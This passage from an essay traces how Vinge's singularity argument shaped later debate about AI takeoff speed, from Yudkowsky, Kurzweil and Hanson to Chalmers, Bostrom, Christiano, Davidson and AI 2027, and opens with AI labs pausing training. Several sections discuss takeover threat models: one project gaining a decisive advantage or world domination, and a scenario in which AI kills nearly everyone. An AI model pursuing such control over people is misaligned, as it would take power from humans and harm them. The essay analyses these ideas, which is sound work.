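The followers may be slower than assumed in the table if they depend on copying the leader, or faster if the pause attracts money and staff to them. Still, by this arithmetic, six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, which is why Amodei could call it "very substantial", but a small part of the time needed to make superhuman intelligence safe, which is why critics thought it trivial.

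The pauses are limited evidence about the effects of competition. All the pauses in training were probably shorter than the lead of a company that was well ahead, so they reduced that lead without clearly ending it. They show that companies will accept a short delay and some expense when they think their safeguards are inadequate, which contradicts the strong claim that competition rules out any voluntary slowing. But Vinge's premise I3 requires only that one unbound developer take each advantage, and at least one developer kept going during every pause.

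The companies intended the pauses to be temporary. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that "the point is not to stop progress". Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In November, staff at both companies were discussing stronger measures, including keeping future models inside the laboratory and halting the training of more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company had decided to take such measures for its next generation of models.

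Even if a joint ban had held perfectly since September, those two months would be little evidence that it could last permanently. A ban with a 5 per cent chance of being broken each month would survive two months about 90 per cent of the time, but ten years only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Developers may also give up more by holding back as they get closer to superhuman intelligence, so early restraint may not last.

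On 30 November OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. So far it has been able to resume training after each pause. Its promise would be much harder to keep if its safeguards were still inadequate after a year and a rival had already overtaken it.

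## How the arguments shaped the debate about AI takeoff

Amodei's waiting periods and OpenAI's proposed limits both assume that people can control the speed of the takeoff, AI researchers' term for the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several people who made the term common had argued with Vinge directly, but most accepted only part of his case. A citation, an acknowledgement or a recorded conversation can show that Vinge influenced a later writer. A similar conclusion is weaker evidence of influence, because Good described runaway machine intelligence before Vinge did, and people worried about arms races long before either of them.

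### Hard and soft takeoff

In his restatement of 16 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge called the sudden transition a hard takeoff and the gradual one a soft takeoff. He didn't define the terms, but his notes on the different routes to the singularity show roughly what he meant. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI. He thought amplified human intelligence might develop slowly and then explosively. He expected a "gentle" takeoff from Metaman, the writer Gregory Stock's name for a global organism made up of people and their machines. (Someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference thought the Metaman transition had happened centuries ago.) He thought amplified intelligence and Metaman were equally likely, and both less likely than a very hard takeoff or no singularity.

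These terms were in use before Vinge's message. Hanson's written comment for the same discussion used "soft take-off" for a change lasting "about a century". He put the term in quotation marks, so he was probably quoting something Vinge had written earlier. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, apparently a few days before Vinge's message, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence enhancement had a "relatively long takeoff time". The word "takeoff" does not appear in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), the interview where Vinge called his view "very narrow". By 2002 the terms needed no explanation on the Extropians list, as *Re: singularity logic loop* shows. One member recalled discussing soft and hard takeoffs at a conference, and described the hardest as one in which an AI writes all the necessary software itself in the last few minutes.

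In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave durations for soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche and suggested it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or as the climax of an arms race. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one.

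How much people could foresee and control now depended on the speed of the takeoff. Vinge still thought there were very good arguments that banning research was futile, but he proposed aiming for a soft takeoff by developing tools that amplify human intelligence. Researchers with such tools might keep up as the runaway approached, and the Internet could bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to advise them. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their brains, so a machine designed from scratch might be safer. Vinge thought this was a valid worry. In response, he suggested encouraging public research and spreading its benefits widely, since nobody could ban secret military work.

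In this version of the inevitability claim, superhuman intelligence is certain to arrive, but people have some influence over how. People who later worked on AI safety also encountered this claim. Much of their debate took place on LessWrong, whose wiki page *AI takeoff* links to Vinge's "Can we avoid a hard take off?"

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky put *Staring into the Singularity* online in 1996, when he was seventeen. Hanson quoted its central passage to the Extropians in 1998. The passage contains nearly the same calculation as Solomonoff's from 1985, in which computers do the research and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last.

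Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also doubted that having twice as many chip researchers next year would halve that time. Yudkowsky conceded that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought.

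Yudkowsky's debt to Vinge is well documented. In a message from September 1998, Hanson quotes him as calling Vinge's paradigm correct but too abstract to debate, and Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* began as a response to the same discussion. But his confidence had a different basis. He told the list that he believed the singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it". Given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to create a superhuman AI within five years, and he expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He never got such a project, so his claim remains untested.

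He was more careful in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, where he rejected every historical analogy, including those that supported his view. He listed possibilities he could not rule out, such as nuclear war and superintelligences that destroy themselves or leave the universe. If none of these happened, he thought a "Strong Singularity" was the most likely result. This prediction is about what technology makes possible and doesn't depend on rivalry between nations or companies.

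In 2000 Yudkowsky and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how to reach the singularity through a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which keeps the event Vinge predicted but omits his claims that it is inevitable and would make human affairs unpredictable. The institute later turned to making such an AI safe, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

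### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to its largest audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He knew Vinge's essay, which his website reprints as *What is the Singularity?*, but he based his own case on a "law of accelerating returns". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* summarises the law as the claim that each stage of evolution or technology supplies better methods for creating the next, and success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. In this account, when any single technology, such as a way of making chips, reaches its limits, another replaces it and overall growth continues.

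Growth of this kind is extremely fast but never becomes infinite, so the curve does not break at any particular date. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected people to create a billion times as much machine intelligence that year as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If capacity doubled every year, choosing a threshold of a million times instead would have made the date ten years earlier. His singularity is a point he selected on a smooth curve, whereas Vinge's is the point where forecasting stops working. Kurzweil also made detailed predictions about life after the singularity, arguing that physicists reason successfully about the inside of black holes without visiting one. Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs.

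Fisher and Severini call Kurzweil's work the most ambitious attempt to show that the transformation is inevitable. Kurzweil traced the growth of order back to the Big Bang and called the singularity humanity's destiny. He and Vinge both thought the singularity was coming, but for different reasons. Vinge's argument relied on competition, so it would fail if every country made and kept a treaty against superhuman AI. Even then, Kurzweil could still expect some other technology to continue the trend.

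Kurzweil's most persistent critic, Theodore Modis, argued that the curve would turn out to be S-shaped. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below its initial value, so early data can't show where the ceiling is. Neither man had a method that could have settled their dispute in advance. Modis had the same difficulty locating the ceiling when he fitted an S-curve to Internet use in 2005. He expected use to level off at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and still rising.

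### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 "singularity" had so many meanings that people could agree on the word while disagreeing about everything else. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky gave each of three schools a core claim and a stronger one:

- **Accelerating change**, with Kurzweil as its best-known member. Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely.
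- **Event horizon**, which he attributed to Vinge. Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict it without being equally smart.
- **Intelligence explosion**, which he attributed to Good and himself. Smarter minds can create still smarter ones. The strong claim is that this feedback will produce superintelligence very quickly.

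Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology follows a curve that can be used to predict dates even after superhuman intelligence arrives, the future is not absolutely unpredictable. A sudden intelligence explosion would also depart from that curve. Anyone who used Kurzweil's charts to support Vinge's claim that we can't foresee what follows superhuman intelligence was therefore combining arguments that undermine each other.

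Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, found nine meanings of "singularity" and observed that Vinge's essay uses several of them.

| Meaning | Someone Sandberg associates with it | Closest claim in Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Part of the background |
| Technology that improves technology | Gary Flake | Runaway, in a broad form |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Runaway |
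| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | The event itself |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Unpredictability |
| Shift to a new form of organisation | Valentin Turchin | The end of the human era |
| Crisis caused by complexity | Didier Sornette | None |
| Point where growth starts to slow | Modis | None |
| Infinite progress in a finite time | Few, if anyone | None |

The inevitability claim is not among the nine, and none of Yudkowsky's schools includes the argument from competition. The lists describe what the singularity would be, while competition is a reason it might come, so the omission makes sense. But it meant people could argue about the singularity for years without examining Vinge's reason for thinking nobody could stop it.

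Sandberg added two distinctions that became more important than the list. A takeoff can be fast or slow, and it can be local (confined to one system or a small group) or global (involving the whole economy).

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the second distinction in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They later collected the posts as a book, with a transcript of their 2011 debate in person. Hanson began by asking whether anyone should invest in an imaginary company called UberTool, which would keep its tools to itself, use each one to improve the others, and eventually take over much of the world economy. He thought investors would rightly be sceptical, because companies usually do better by buying most of their tools from specialists, and their discoveries leak to others.

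Hanson expected change to be rapid. In an essay on the economics of the singularity for the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, he pointed out that farming and then industry had each sped up economic growth by a factor of 60 to 250. If the next transition did the same, an economy that doubles every 15 years would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson records that Vinge credited the essay with "spectacular insights" and with avoiding much of the subject's distracting weirdness. But Hanson thought many companies would share this growth because they would trade with and learn from one another. He also thought intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, which no single project could gather alone.

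Yudkowsky replied that the human brain differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet humans dominate the planet, so a modest improvement in the design of a mind might have enormous effects. An AI could also rewrite its own thought process, which no company can do to its employees. Its competitors' improvements might be useless to it because they were made for a different design. In his view, one project could go from obscurity to dominance before others could copy it.

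Hanson and Yudkowsky had both debated Vinge in 1998, which directly connects their views to his arguments, but neither kept his claim that superhuman intelligence makes human affairs unpredictable. Hanson applied ordinary economics to a world of machine minds. Yudkowsky thought the final outcome would depend on the goals of the first superintelligence, which its makers could choose if they knew how. Their disagreement also affects the argument from competition, because in Hanson's scenario rivalry continues throughout the takeoff and limits what any one party can do, whereas in Yudkowsky's it may cause a race to start the takeoff, after which one winner ends the rivalry.

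### Chalmers replaces inevitability with a condition

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument is:

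- D1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- D2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- D3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
- D4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

He was conservative about time. "Before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades.

To support D1, Chalmers argued that unguided evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Failing that, they could copy a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does. D2 requires that people create AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get better results. Having children produces human intelligence but isn't extendible, and copying a brain might not be either. Training a machine probably is, because people can add computing power or find a better algorithm.

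D3 comes from repeating the step. A machine slightly better than people at designing machines builds one slightly better than itself, and so on. The argument works only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If the first machine improves on its makers by 10 per cent, the second on the first by 5, the third by 2.5, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the people who built the first one. Chalmers therefore had to assume that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is close to R3, although he didn't need each step to come sooner than the last. He treated a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster, as a separate process that might accompany an explosion of intelligence.

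A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers named disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. Vinge had claimed that a ban would only hand the advance to someone else, whereas Chalmers counts a ban that works as a defeater. D4 predicts superintelligence only if there are no defeaters, so it would remain true even if a treaty banning superintelligence held forever.

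The condition makes D4 much easier to defend, but less useful to a government that wants to know whether a treaty would work. It could also have made the argument empty if "defeater" meant any reason for failure. Chalmers avoided this by not counting limits on what is possible as defeaters. If intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, D3 would be false, and he could not defend it by calling the ceiling a defeater.

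Chalmers cited both Good and Vinge. He took the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and unpredictable change as a looser one. His defeaters resemble the exceptions in Yudkowsky's 1998 message, but there is no sign that he got the idea from it. Fisher and Severini would add a "competition explosion" to his two processes, because later writers who think AI will transform the world also appeal to rivalry in their arguments.

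### Bostrom without the word

Bostrom objected in 1998 to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, used Good's term instead and asked what assumptions would make such an explosion plausible and what evidence supported them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an almost religious aura. He discussed separately several questions that Vinge had combined.

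The first question was how fast a takeoff would be. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modeled the growth rate of a system's intelligence as the effort going into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, or how strongly it resists improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises with its intelligence, and growth is exponential even if recalcitrance stays constant.

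He then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. The answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the leader's head start. A project six months ahead would finish a one-week takeoff before any rival began, but it would have rivals close behind for almost all of a ten-year takeoff. His model thus allowed for both Yudkowsky's single winner and Hanson's many competitors.

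Bostrom based predictions about a superintelligence on its designers' intended goals and on instrumental convergence, and added that one created from a human template may inherit human motives. He agreed with Vinge that superintelligence could end human control, but rejected the conclusion that nobody could say anything useful about it beforehand.

Bostrom did not argue that superintelligence was inevitable, and he relied on the expert surveys he had conducted with Müller to estimate when it might arrive. Fisher and Severini suspect that Vinge still influenced these estimates, because most of the respondents came from conferences whose participants may have absorbed singularity thinking. This is plausible, but it is an inference, since the surveys didn't record what respondents had read.

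### What counts as slow

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, shifted the debate from how long the takeoff would last to what happens before it. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows about 3 per cent a year and takes over two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has experienced.

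Christiano reasoned that before someone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and that this earlier AI will already have large effects. For any given arrival date of superintelligence, a slow takeoff means that the world changes more in the years before, and in that sense progress is faster. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that economic growth would give warning of superintelligence, since he thought one project might find the crucial step before less capable systems had changed much of the economy.

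Christiano's definition improves on "hard" and "soft" in one way, because statisticians could eventually check whether a takeoff met it. But it measures economic growth, not the machines' abilities. If a company built a superintelligence and kept it in the laboratory, his measure would show no takeoff until the economy responded.

Later users have mixed these definitions. A change that took two years would be soft by Vinge's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and either slow or fast by Christiano's, depending on how the economy had grown beforehand. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* says that a soft takeoff takes years or decades. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, reports that people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that policymakers who hear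 "slow" will think they have plenty of time. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or a return to "soft" and "hard".

Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled this kind of gradual takeoff in detail in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of the economy's intellectual tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Suppose the last tasks need 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first 20 per cent, counting better algorithms as extra power. If that power grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. But growth speeds up along the way, because AI helps to design chips and algorithms, and investors spend more as it becomes more useful. Davidson's rough median was three years, with a wide range on either side.

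In this model, a takeoff has a distance and a speed that people can estimate. The model provides a timetable for the approach to superhuman AI but almost no information about the world that follows. This fits Vinge's 2010 remark that people had learned more about the approach than about the aftermath.

### The arguments in 2025

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, tells the story of such a takeoff month by month. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one and divided by how much AI would speed up the research. A step that would take people ten years takes about five months if research runs 25 times as fast. In the story, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and a race between the United States and China makes each side afraid to stop. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills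 nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control of their systems.

Of the later works, the scenario comes closest to Vinge's combination of runaway intelligence and rivalry. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues treated slowing down as a real choice. They also described in detail what happens after superhuman AI exists, while warning that their forecasts became much less certain after 2026.

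Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Its timing suggests that they developed it independently, though it reads like a reply. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly even when laboratories move fast. They reject technological determinism. They also doubt that a single scale of intelligence is useful for thinking about what machines can do to people, and focus instead on power, which depends on what people allow a machine to control.

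Hanson and More had made similar points about slow institutions in 1998. Like More's version, this argument is weaker against a runaway takeoff inside an AI company, where the *AI 2027* scenario begins.

Sam Altman combined the two traditions in a June 2025 essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, using vocabulary that descends from Vinge's to describe a smooth curve closer to Kurzweil's. Klainerman quotes its opening: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, whereas Vinge's metaphor was about the centre. Altman thought nobody would reverse the process, but he expected it to be gradual and manageable, and he offered dated forecasts for 2026 and 2027. He therefore kept the claim that the singularity is inevitable and dropped most of the claim that it is unpredictable. Fisher and Severini found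 the same combination in his writing from 2021, where he called the coming future "unstoppable" and based it on a Moore's law for everything.

Klainerman also traces the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, to Vinge's 1983 column. The link is weaker than he suggests, because the statement is a single sentence with no citations and the passage he quotes from the column is about a world beyond human understanding rather than extinction. Vinge did mention extinction as a possibility in 1993. Many signatories probably knew the argument through Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who had both changed it considerably.

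| Author | Runaway claim | Unpredictability claim | Inevitability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1998–2005 | Kept, with the speed left open | Weakened to "less understandable", worst in a hard takeoff | Kept if the singularity is possible, but people may influence its form |
| Yudkowsky, 1996–2008 | Kept and strengthened, in a single project | Held at first, later limited to particular actions | Replaced by confidence in the technology, with exceptions |
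| Kurzweil, 2005 | Changed to smooth acceleration | Rejected | Kept, because of a law of evolution and not rivalry |
| Hanson, 1998–2008 | Changed to faster growth of the whole economy | Rejected | Not his subject |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Kept, without requiring each step to be faster | Set aside as a looser meaning | Changed to "absent defeaters" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Kept, with several possible speeds | Rejected where goals can be inferred | Not asserted |
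| Christiano, 2018 | Kept, with visible economic effects first | Weakened, since people get warning | Not his subject |
| Davidson, 2023 | Kept, as a model with uncertain inputs | Rejected for the approach, open for the aftermath | Not asserted |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Kept, over months | Weakened to growing uncertainty | Rivalry kept, but a slowdown is possible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Rejected as a guide to effects on society | Rejected for the coming decades | Rejected |
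| Altman, 2025 | Kept, in a gentle form | Mostly rejected | Kept |
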